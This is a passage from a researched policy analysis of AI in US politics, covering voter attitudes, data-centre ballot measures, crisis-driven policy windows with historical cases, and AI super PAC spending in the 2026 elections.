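It is less clear how many people vote based on AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll of registered voters in May, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. But respondents can call an issue urgent without giving anything up for it. The September poll asked people to rate the government's goals within AI policy, not whether AI matters more to them than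 prices or health care. The AI super PACs' standard strategy is to run advertisements about other subjects that never mention AI, which suggests that it doesn't matter more to voters.

Voters who do care about AI also have no obvious party to reward. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. This weakens the effect of concern about AI on votes in a general election, where most people choose by party, but it matters less in a primary.

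### Data centres, jobs and catastrophe

The best evidence that people act politically on AI comes from votes on data centres. In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across the measures rejected data centre development.

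People vote on one subject by itself in a ballot measure, so the 77% is another measurement of *m*, and it comes from places where opponents had already organised. Two other facts are better evidence about *s*. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so people gave up their own time to get them onto the ballot. Candidates also thought the issue would win votes. In Texas, data centres featured prominently in Democratic platforms for offices from senator down, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat nicknamed an opponent "Data Center Darline".

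But people have mostly local and practical reasons for opposing data centres. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Opponents also cite air pollution and water use. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses.

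Worry about jobs is also widespread. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose biggest worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator* and said, about where AI might end up, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

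That may be how many people feel about catastrophic risk. They want the government to keep AI under human control, but they have not organised around it as they have around electricity bills. This matters to a safety donor because the policies that address the two worries have little in common. If a town bans a data centre, the company can build it elsewhere. If a developer settles complaints about bills by paying for its own power, the models it trains there will be no safer. Enough local bans might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but the people who voted for them can be satisfied without anyone writing a testing standard.

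### Does spending on both sides help the popular side?

Spending by the super PAC networks Leading the Future and Public First may be drawing more attention to AI. Daniel Eth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that this helps the side that wants regulation. He wrote the piece soon after news broke that Public First would oppose Leading the Future. He expects people to see Leading the Future's money as an attempt to weaken AI rules and Public First's as an attempt to strengthen them. A fight between two huge super PACs also makes a good story, so spending by either side draws attention to AI. In his view, as more people vote based on AI, politicians have more reason to follow voters, who want regulation, instead of donors.

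If this is right, industry donors partly work against themselves, while a safety donor's dollar both helps a candidate and makes the public's existing view count for more. Eth adds that politicians who have donors on both sides are freer to side with the voters, and that Leading the Future's support may become a liability. Alex Bores campaigned on the network's attacks against him.

The claim that attention makes politicians follow voters has the most support, from Culpepper's cases and the disaster studies. The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws also fits it. There is less evidence that the spending creates much attention. People who see an advertisement about health care learn nothing about AI, and they find out who paid for it only if a journalist or the candidate under attack tells them. Data centres became a voting issue largely because of electricity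 bills and local organising. The networks' spending may also have contributed, but nobody has measured how much.

Eth's claim that voters want regulation is true in general but harder to apply to particular decisions. When opinion on a decision is evenly split, public attention does little to reduce a donor's influence. Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. The question was not quite about preemption, but the answers suggest that many voters have no firm view on whether state or federal rules should prevail. Suppose the margin on preemption is 2 points. In the imaginary district above, even if one voter in fifty chose a candidate based on that issue, siding with the donor would put only 120 votes at risk, while the donor's advertising is worth 1,000.

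A legislator under pressure to do something about AI will also tend to choose whatever is most popular. Voting to end tax breaks for data centres lets a member tell voters that Congress is standing up to the AI companies. The member may then feel less need to vote for testing rules that few constituents have heard of. Letting data centres define the issue is also risky for safety donors. Republicans and Democrats give similar priority to human control of AI, but differ more over its environmental harm. If the public debate is mainly about environmental harm, AI regulation as a whole could become a party issue, making it harder for safety rules to get the 60 votes they need in the Senate.

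The data centre fights may still help safety donors indirectly. Voters who distrust AI companies because of their energy bills might reward a candidate who is tough on those companies on any issue. Eth also expected Leading the Future to spend money on battles over data centres and energy that Public First could avoid. The November results make that spending more likely, because the industry now has dozens of local defeats to reverse or work around.

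Many decisions about AI will get little public attention even if AI becomes a leading election issue. Voters who are angry about AI will not read the clauses that define which models a law covers or who may audit them. Companies can give way on the issues that make headlines and still fight over these clauses. Safety donors can do the same, because low public attention favours whoever has expertise and good contacts. In Denmark, trade unions have long benefited from private deals with employers, and Morgan and Ibsen describe three-way talks in 2012 that broke down after a technical issue drew public attention. A safety donor who pays specialists to draft an audit rule is in a similar position to those unions. More public attention would make Congress more likely to pass some AI law, but would give the specialists less control over what is in it.

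## Do crises give prepared spenders more influence?

A donor might pay specialists to draft an AI audit rule that Congress has no plans to consider, in case officials suddenly want one later. Four American cases since 2001 suggest that this kind of preparation helps a great deal when something forces Congress to act, and much less when Congress can put the problem off.

### How a window opens

The best-known theory comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three largely separate streams, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention, and one can gain it through worsening statistics, reports of failing programmes or a sudden disaster. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream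 consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe the public mood is.

In Kingdon's model, major policy change becomes possible when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics coincide. A disaster or an election makes officials want to act, but someone has to persuade them that an existing proposal solves the problem they now care about. Kingdon called the people who invest time and money in doing this policy entrepreneurs. They have to be quick, because most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out. Attention moves to another problem. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. Few bills can be developed to that standard in the week after a disaster.

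Frank Baumgartner, who led the study of 98 lobbying issues, had earlier developed a related theory, punctuated equilibrium, with Bryan Jones. In this theory, sudden change interrupts long periods of stability. Officials can attend to only a few issues at once, so they leave the rest to specialised committees, agencies and lobbyists, who rarely want much change. When an issue reaches presidents, party leaders or committees that had no part in the old arrangement, policy can change a lot quickly. The lobbying study fits this pattern, since policy on most issues did not change, but the changes that did occur were usually large. Donors' contacts can therefore lose value in a crisis, because a lobbyist who knows the usual committee may not know whoever takes over.

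Thomas Birkland, who studied which events have this effect, defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Such events are "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will matter. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get just as much attention but don't often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues suggest this is because advocates on such divisive issues flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. It also usually takes several events that expose the same weakness, rather than one, to open a policy window.

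The value of paying for a proposal in advance therefore depends partly on timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window for AI legislation has a 10% chance of opening each year and that a draft bill stays usable for five years. There is a 41% chance that a window opens while the draft is usable. If faster AI progress raises the annual chance to 30% but makes the draft obsolete after one year, that chance falls to 30%. Rewriting the draft every year for five years would raise it to 83%, at up to five times the cost. Fast progress thus favours funding a permanent team over a single report.

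### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, finds that the attacks created an opportunity for ideas that largely existed already. The Reagan administration and the first Bush administration had both proposed some of the act's most disputed provisions, and Congress had rejected them, according to Global Issues' *The USA PATRIOT Act Was Planned Before 9/11*. *PATRIOT Act*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, reports that after the attacks Attorney General John Ashcroft gave Congress one week to pass the bill without changes. Congress took longer and made some changes.

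The people who had prepared were mostly government lawyers, so the case is strong evidence that having a text ready helps, but almost no evidence about donors' money. It also shows how much the content of a hurried law depends on who drafts it. Bendix and Quirk (2013), in *Institutional Failure in Surveillance Policymaking*, report that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee insisted that the surveillance powers expire after four years unless Congress renewed them. On the morning of the vote, the Speaker replaced the House bill with the Senate's, which the administration had partly drafted. The Senate bill set expiry dates in only one part. National security letters, which let the FBI demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval, were in another part and became permanent. Nobody in Congress mentioned them during the floor debates. The FBI issued about 140,000 of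 them between 2003 and 2005.

Opponents organised later, around a different clause. From 2003 the American Library Association led protests against business-records orders, which librarians feared would let the FBI track what people read. Congress responded by raising the standard of evidence for these orders. An audit then found that the FBI had obtained only 36 of them in five years, and none for library files. Bendix and Quirk conclude that Congress had acted on baseless fears. That seems too harsh, because the librarians were right that the clause was too loose. It became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

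Congress had overwhelmingly renewed the Patriot Act's expiring powers until Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the bulk collection in 2013, according to The Intercept (2015). Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016) recounts that a federal appeals court declared the programme unlawful in 2015 and Congress replaced it less than a month later. Civil liberties groups thus waited 14 years for a large correction, which came only after a second shock. The Justice Department benefited less from having a draft ready when there was no new emergency. In February 2003 the Center for Public Integrity published the department's leaked draft of a sequel to the act, which caused a public outcry, and Congress never passed it.

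### Dodd–Frank

The financial crisis led to reform more slowly. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and President Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act, the main American reform of bank regulation, in July 2010. The idea for one of its best-known parts, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, predates the crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed in 2007 that a federal agency check mortgages and credit cards for safety, as another agency already did for toasters. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer groups, unions and civil rights organisations, campaigned for the law. Banks had far more money and won exemptions and softer wording, but they could not stop the law.

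Dodd–Frank left regulators to write several hundred rules, and the banks could afford to keep lawyers and lobbyists working on them for years after most voters had stopped paying attention. The banks also lobbied Congress again. One section of the law required them to move some of their trading in derivatives, which are bets on the prices of other assets, out of the units that hold government-insured deposits. Congress repealed most of that section in December 2014 through a clause in a large spending bill. The clause closely followed a draft by Citigroup lobbyists. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets.

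Much of the law lasted, including the requirement to pass many derivatives trades through central clearing houses. The consumer bureau operated for more than a decade before the Trump administration tried in 2025 to dismiss most of its staff. Even so, the 2014 repeal suggests that preparation also helps opponents of regulation. Citigroup's lobbyists had a text ready when Congress faced a spending deadline, which helped them as much as a disaster would have. A safety donor who spends everything on getting a law passed will have nothing left for the years in which officials decide how to interpret it.

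### The climate bill that had everything ready

Supporters of the Waxman–Markey climate bill were unusually well prepared, but the bill failed in the Senate. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, traces it to the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that started in 2007 and published a negotiated blueprint in January 2009. Both presidential candidates had supported cap and trade in 2008, and the Democrats now held the White House and both chambers of Congress. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. Thirteen months later, the Senate's leader gave up on passing it because no version could get 60 votes.

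Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, reports that this was about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending at the time. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated the effect of this spending. They first worked out which companies stood to gain or lose by comparing share prices with the bill's perceived odds of passing, which they took from the price of bets in a prediction market. If a company's shares fell 0.2% whenever the odds rose by 10 percentage points, for example, investors expected the law to cost it about 2% of its value.

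Companies with more at stake in the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying, whether the bill would help or hurt them. In Meng and Rode's model of this spending, where each company lobbies for its own benefit, the expected losers lobbied more effectively. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago institute where Rode worked, gives the bill a 55% chance of becoming law without lobbying and a 42% chance with it, even though the expected winners outspent the losers. Multiplying the 13-point drop by $467 billion, an estimate of the climate damage the law would have prevented, gives a social cost of about $60 billion.

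The 13 points are a model estimate, not a count of changed votes. The data also cover only publicly listed companies, so they leave out environmental groups and privately owned firms, and they don't measure advertising or protests. Still, the result helps in estimating the marginal value of a dollar. Kang's figures for energy policies imply about $1.1 million of lobbying per policy and a 0.05-point shift in the odds. The climate fight cost over 600 times as much and moved the odds about 260 times as far. The comparison is rough because the 13 points are the net effect after the two sides partly cancelled each other out, but it fits the diminishing returns that Meng's research group, emLab, also reports.

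Skocpol blames the defeat on how the campaign spent its money. Insiders negotiated the details while advertisements asked the public to support climate action in general. A month before the House vote, only 24% of people polled said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents made the concrete claim that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year. Health reform was in similar trouble in early 2010, but a national network of supporters kept pressing Democrats until they passed it. The climate campaign had no such network. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* replies that campaigners always knew they needed allies outside Washington and tried to recruit them, so the problem was execution. In both accounts, a finished blueprint and business support were not enough to pass the bill.

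In April 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The spill made the Senate climate bill harder to pass, even though an environmental disaster might be expected to help an environmental bill. The compromise behind the bill relied on benefits for oil-producing states, which became harder to offer after the spill. A crisis can therefore destroy a deal that advocates negotiated for calmer times. Skocpol also argues that the campaign for the bill provoked and strengthened its opponents, which would make *Δ* negative for at least some of the money. After 2010 climate advocates had to rely mostly on powers the Environmental Protection Agency already held.

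### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

Of these cases, COVID-19 counts most against the expectation that a catastrophe will change policy. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed $30 billion for preventing the next pandemic. Guarding Against Pandemics, a new group run by Gabe Bankman-Fried and funded by his brother Sam, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, lobbied for the full amount. In its fundraising post, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, the group urged donors to act "before this political window of opportunity closes". It had hired a lobbying firm and bought two rounds of advertising, each costing at least $100,000. InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried* lists 26 lobbyists and more than $1 million in lobbying in 2022.

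The White House still cut its pandemic preparedness request to $15 billion as a first payment, and the bill before Congress then included about $10 billion. Only $3 billion of that was for laboratories, vaccines and treatments, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. That bill collapsed, but in December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which improved data collection and created a White House office to coordinate preparations. The act had no major new funding, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022).

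Even these measures have not lasted well. The pandemic preparedness office had 15 staff at its peak in 2024 and stood empty from mid-2025 until the White House appointed a single official in July 2026, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. The authorisation for the main preparedness law lapsed at the end of 2023, according to *Twenty years of PAHPA* (Reiling, 2026).

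In an interview quoted by Election Law Blog, Sam Bankman-Fried said that nobody was lobbying for pandemic preparedness and that "the default for everything is inaction." He and his brother had kept the issue quiet, hoping to get the money into the budget before it became a partisan fight. Harris described the weakness of this plan in *The American Prospect* in 2021. When a bill has a fixed total, the first items cut are those no group of voters will miss, however cheap and useful they are. Pensioners' groups, by contrast, would have protested at once over a lost benefit. Quiet politics may work for a clause that costs nothing, but $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had to compete with other programmes.

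COVID-19 also fits Birkland's definition poorly, because it spread for months, affected everyone and had been predicted by experts. By the time Congress was negotiating over prevention, its members had already approved huge sums for the response, and officials who have just spent billions on a problem can believe it is dealt with.

This defeat doesn't prove that the lobbying was a bad bet. The group wanted about $20 billion more than the bill contained. In Kang's most favourable estimate, $3 million of lobbying for a policy raises its chance of enactment by 0.05 percentage points, and 0.05% of $20 billion is $10 million. If a public dollar spent on preparedness is worth a dollar, the expected benefit was about three times the cost, even though by far the most likely outcome was to get nothing.

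### Objections to betting on a crisis

The theory is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. Historians notice the proposal that someone had ready in 2001 and forget the hundreds that nobody ever used. Including two cases in which the main proposal failed reduces this bias, but all four cases are famous fights, and nobody has a list of the crises that passed without a serious attempt at reform. The theory also risks being circular, because people judge whether a window was open by whether Congress acted, while a donor needs to know in time to spend.

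Some policy windows are more predictable. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists a change of government as one thing that opens them, and elections have fixed dates. Some laws also expire on set dates, and spending bills have deadlines. Both the pandemic law and Citigroup's repeal passed as part of spending bills. A donor can prepare for these events without forecasting a disaster.

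Opponents can prepare too, and they may have more to gain from it. When lawmakers need to act quickly, industry lobbyists can offer a finished bill that looks decisive but requires little of their clients. Preparation then makes a law more likely to pass but doesn't make it better. Even the side that wins may regret a hurried law. Civil liberties groups had almost no time to read the Patriot Act, but the government also got poor rules from it, including business-records orders that took investigators an average of 147 days to obtain. In the formula, a crisis can raise *P* and *Δ* but reduce *B*, or even make it negative if the text contains a serious mistake that Congress leaves in place for a decade.

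### Has AI had its window?

The closest thing to an AI crisis so far followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most powerful models. That October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Congress passed no comparable law, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union got further because its legislators were already negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. They added rules for general-purpose models to the bill and adopted it in 2024.

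ChatGPT's release was sudden and widely known, but it had hurt few people. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software vulnerabilities, comes closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it revealed a specific future harm. But Anthropic limited the model's release when it announced the danger, which made it easier for Congress to wait. Neither event has produced broad federal rules, apart from the White House's actions in autumn 2026, which did not need a vote in Congress. If policy windows usually open after several similar events, these two may still help open one later.

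Some people doubt that even a serious incident would help. In early 2021, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares advised colleagues to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022), he concludes that those efforts had achieved "approximately nothing". Governments were still funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though only a few researchers had a stake in continuing it. Far more money depends on AI, so Soares expects coordination on AI to be much harder.

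Commenters replied that governments had acted forcefully after September 11 and before the Y2K computer bug, and that one failure is weak evidence. One listed conditions that make action more likely, including a sharp, sudden harm, a personal threat to decision-makers and an available response. Another said that campaigners outside effective altruism, the movement Soares was addressing, normally expect major legislation to take six to ten years. A third asked whether Soares would reconsider if the government restricted gain-of-function research within a year. President Trump ordered a moratorium nearly three years later, in 2025, with deadlines of up to 180 days for new guidelines. NOTUS reports that officials had still not finished the guidelines a year after the order because the people responsible kept leaving.

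Whether an AI incident opens a policy window probably depends on the type of incident. An AI-assisted attack that shut down one city's hospitals would meet every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Gradual job losses would be more like COVID-19, with bad statistics accumulating while people argued about the cause. A testing law would be a plausible response to the attack but an odd one to the job losses, so a safety donor would need more than one draft bill.

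Proposals exist for the first kind of incident. Anthropic's framework includes the power to block a model's release, which officials might want after an attack. But the framework still needs a sponsor, a budget and an agency able to carry it out. Industry donors have their own proposal, preemption. After an incident, they could offer a modest national safety standard as the urgent response and attach the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99–1 in calmer conditions.

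## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

Industry donors who want Congress to override state AI laws spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and safety donors built a rival operation. AI super PACs on all sides spent about $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The candidate who attracted the most money lost a primary in June, and most of the candidates the super PACs backed in close races lost in November. The spending may still have been worthwhile, because the donors also hoped to influence politicians they spent nothing on.

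### The crypto model

Both AI networks resemble Fairshake, a group of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry launched in late 2023. Its main donors are Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*, part of Molly White's spending tracker. The network has separate arms for supporting Republicans and Democrats, so it can help friendly candidates in both parties' primaries. Its advertisements typically don't mention cryptocurrency.

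Fairshake held far more money than any one race required, gave modest help to many allies, and spent very large sums against a few critics. In 2024 it spent $131 million on 71 races, according to *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*, an analysis by Americans for Financial Reform. Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* reports that it spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and a similar amount helping each of two Democrats who won Senate seats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego. Its most prominent target, the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, lost that November. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, drew the lesson that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", as quoted in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

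A plan like this can be cheap if it works, because other politicians take one candidate's defeat as a warning. Spending $10 million to beat one candidate works out to less than $19,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress who might hear about it.

The plan worked less well in 2026. Crypto PACs spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, nearly five times what they spent on any other race, and Brown won. They had also spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, but she won the primary and then the seat. In a House primary in the same state, La Shawn Ford, who had supported state bills to regulate AI and crypto, won even though Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). The network did better in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against an independent, Dan Osborn, and the Republican senator Pete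 Ricketts kept his seat.

Fairshake's reputation had not been enough to get the crypto industry's bill through Congress either. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, notes that in September the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, which would have created a federal framework for digital assets. This was before Brown's victory in November gave politicians a reason to fear Fairshake less. The network still has $67.4 million.

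### Who paid, and how much

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025. Its strategists include Zac Moffatt, a former adviser to Mitt Romney, and one who also works for Fairshake. Its arm Think Big supports Democratic candidates, and another arm, American Mission, supports Republicans. A third, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres in mid-October 2026. The network's 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

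Four people provided nearly all the super PACs' money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Carson leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Anthropic employees gave the network's super PACs about $3.15 million, including nearly $1 million from one member of the technical staff. Two smaller committees, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, campaigned independently for AI rules. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back.

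Reports on these groups often mix money that a group has announced, raised or spent, and the differences are large.

| Network | Announced, including its nonprofit | Raised by its super PACs | Spent on congressional races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80.8 million, including $75.1 million by the lead committee | $37.6 million in 50 races |
| Public First | $80 million by June 2026 | $12.9 million by late October | $23.3 million in 14 races by late October |

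Leading the Future announced the $140 million figure itself, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is almost $60 million more than the super PACs' receipts. The difference probably includes the nonprofit's undisclosed income, and may include pledges. Public First Action's $80 million also overstates what was available for elections, since Anthropic gave $40 million of it on the condition that none of that money be used to influence elections. Public First's super PACs spent more than the tracker shows them raising, so the tracker's record of their income must be incomplete.

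A committee's reported spending can include transfers to other committees as well as money spent on campaigns. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Leading the Future's lead committee had spent $24.39 million by the end of March 2026, but nothing on independent expenditures. Most of the money had gone to its two partisan arms, which received $10 million each and used it for campaigns. Adding up the three committees' spending therefore counts that $20 million twice. The money is also hard to trace after it leaves the network. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that more than $30 million passed through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says violates disclosure rules.

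Most of Meta's money doesn't appear in these totals because it is for state elections. The company prepared to spend $65 million through its super PACs, in states including California, Illinois and Texas (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists four committees: Forge the Future in Texas, Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million. The last two were dormant when the tracker recorded them, and Meta's recorded spending was only $1.9 million. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for state legislative candidates.

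Counts of total AI election spending vary by date and by which committees they include. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, put the total at $43.3 million in early summer, according to WYSU (2026). Transformer counted more than $50 million in late June. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) listed $54 million as of June 12, using tax records and other sources as well as federal election filings. By August, White's tracker showed $55.5 million in federal races alone.

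White's later total of $79 million covers the whole election cycle. About $61 million of it came from Leading the Future and from Public First before its final two weeks. The rest came from smaller groups and from Public First in those two weeks. The $250 million figure in headlines also includes the $170 million that crypto PACs spent.

### New York's 12th District

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in central Manhattan, was the only race in which both networks spent heavily against each other. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary effectively decided who would succeed Representative Jerry Nadler. In November 2025, Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the state assembly. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, said the same day that the attack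 would strengthen Bores's reputation on AI safety.

Almost two-thirds of the spending for and against Bores came in about the last three weeks before the June 23 primary, when each extra advertisement probably mattered least. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $4.17 million against him and $5.5 million in support. By the primary, the totals were about $8 million against and $19 million in support. Public First supplied about $13.2 million of the $19 million. The rest came from You Can Push Back and other committees, which the often-quoted total of $21.3 million leaves out.

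The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin credits a backlash against the attack, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. But Calvin supports the same cause as Bores. Voters also got to know the candidates during those months, and groups on Bores's side spent $19 million, more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of that spending, though the attack probably helped to attract some of it.

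The support also gave Bores's rivals a reason to attack him. In an early June debate, Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, said Bores complained about one AI company's millions but kept quiet about money from Anthropic and a crypto billionaire. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, called Bores's proposed regulation "a dream come true" for technology companies, according to Fortune (2026).

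Lasher won with 39% of the vote, Bores came second and Schlossberg was a distant third. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that people had expected Lasher to beat Bores. Lasher also benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to the same article, so AI companies were not the only large source of outside money. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

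The choice between the two leading candidates mattered less for AI policy than one might expect from the $27 million spent. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores, so *B* in the formula was small. It was not zero, because Bores might have been a more expert and persistent champion of that agenda in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop Bores, but the winner also supported the RAISE Act.

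Neither network celebrated Bores's defeat. Josh Vlasto, who co-founded Leading the Future, said only that it would keep backing candidates who support national AI rules. Calvin took the lack of boasting as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the defeat. Bores told Jenkins that the race had moved AI from a "minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics. Before the vote, however, Bores had set a harder test, saying in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that the outcome would "tell every other politician whether AI can be checked at all." The result didn't clearly settle that question, because Bores lost narrowly and to another supporter of regulation.

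### Donors have second thoughts

The fight also caused problems inside OpenAI. In a June blog post, the company said that no outside political group represented its views. Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff that Leading the Future had "become so much of a distraction" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In February, Leading the Future had told reporters to expect another $25 million from the couple by the end of March. The public didn't learn of the change until the end of September.

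In July, a group of OpenAI employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. That group believes pressure from inside and outside the company changed Brockman's mind, and Brockman's message supports at least part of that account. Bad publicity among a donor's colleagues is harder for a super PAC to survive than bad publicity among voters who don't know who funds it, particularly when three or four donors provide nearly all the money.

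In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman had an interest in distancing the company from an unpopular network, but it is unusual for the head of a company to call its president's political investment a failure before the election.

### November

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge's analysis, published five days before the vote, found that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres.

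The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help the Republican Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. White's first count was nearly $4.1 million, and a later version of the tracker has $5.2 million. These totals include spending on Graham's primary runoff, so not all of the money went to the November election. Data centres were one of the few AI issues that voters were already angry about. Andrews had made Graham's support for them a campaign issue, and one of the two committees existed specifically to back candidates who favour data centres.

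White listed 12 competitive general election races with results by the next morning, and AI groups had spent money in nine of them.

| Race | AI money, in the primary or general election | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group) | Lost |
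| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Public First) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Leading the Future); $612,000 against (Guardrails Alliance) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Alliance for a Better Future) | Lost |
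| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First); $977,000 for the Democrat, Manny Rutinel (You Can Push Back) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Won |

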